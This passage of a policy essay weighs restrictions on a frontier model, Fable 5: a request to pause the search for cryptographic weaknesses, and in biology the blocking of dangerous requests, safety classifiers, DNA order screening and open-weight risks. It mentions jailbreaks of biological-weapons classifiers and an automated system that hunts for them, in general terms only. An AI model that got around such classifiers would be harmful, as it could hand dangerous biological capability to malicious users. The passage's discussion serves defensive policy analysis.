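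The two companies may be the only ones able to find such weaknesses at the moment, and breaking a widely used code could expose millions of systems at once. Both are reasons to act while the companies have no equal. But replacing a code throughout the world's software takes years, so a pause of a few months would leave most of the work undone. It could even delay the start, since engineers can't replace a code until someone tells them it is weak.

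Goldwasser's point about rivals is also stronger for mathematics than for a product. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for every user, but a weakness in a code exists whether or not an American company looks for it. A foreign agency that found it first would have strong reason to keep it secret. The NSA also has mixed interests, because it both protects American communications and breaks foreign ones, and an unpublished weakness can help it break them.

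The companies' response suggests that policy could restrict the dangerous findings rather than the search for them. Researchers could keep looking for weaknesses while a small group controls the details and warns the people who need to replace the code. This would protect the public only if the warnings go out promptly, and the companies would have to decide with the government who counts as a defender. The request is also another test of disclosure, because both companies reported what they had found and were reportedly asked in reply to stop looking.

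### Biology

Defenders of computer networks often need to ask the same questions as attackers, but the overlap is smaller in biology. Most doctors and public health workers don't need a model to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, and the researchers who do need related information mostly work for institutions that a developer can check. Blocking dangerous requests therefore hinders defenders less in biology on average, though it is a significant burden for virologists and drug developers who have had to apply for separate access to Anthropic's models.

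Blocking may also be more beneficial in biology. The attackers of most concern there are novices, who would probably find it hardest to switch to a substitute. Anthropic believes Fable 5 could give a malicious user biological abilities unavailable elsewhere, which would be hard to claim about its hacking skills now. One successful biological attack could kill a great many people, and there is no equivalent of a software update that could protect everyone else within a few weeks.

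This last difference weakens the case for a short restriction. Four or five months is long enough to repair a lot of software but usually too short to develop, test and distribute a vaccine, especially against an unknown pathogen, so protection in biology has to last longer.

Closed models can provide selective access through classifiers and vetting, as long as the classifiers resist jailbreaks. Anthropic's policy commits it to keeping classifiers at least as strong as its first ones, with exemptions for trusted users. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company has built an automated system that finds jailbreaks of its biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its April to September reward programmes combined. This suggests that Anthropic can now search for weaknesses continuously, though many may remain.

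If a developer published a comparable open-weight model, those classifiers would lose much of their value, as they already have for some hacking tasks. Nobody has publicly measured how soon this might happen. Developers of open-weight models could filter dangerous biology out of the training data, but Tse and colleagues warn that a user can still supply the missing information, for instance by connecting the model to a search tool.

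Controls on supplies would work whichever model the attacker used. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens, and Tse and colleagues mention making such checks mandatory as a way to make society more resilient. There are far fewer DNA suppliers than vulnerable computer networks, so governments could realistically regulate the suppliers. The checks would miss orders placed with suppliers that don't take part, and might miss a new sequence unlike that of any known pathogen.

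The case for permanent blocks is therefore stronger in biology than in cybersecurity, and it applies to every capable closed model. But it doesn't justify withdrawing a whole product, because most people use Fable 5 for other things. Anthropic had no precise biology classifier at launch, so it blocked nearly all biology questions and still sold the model for other uses.
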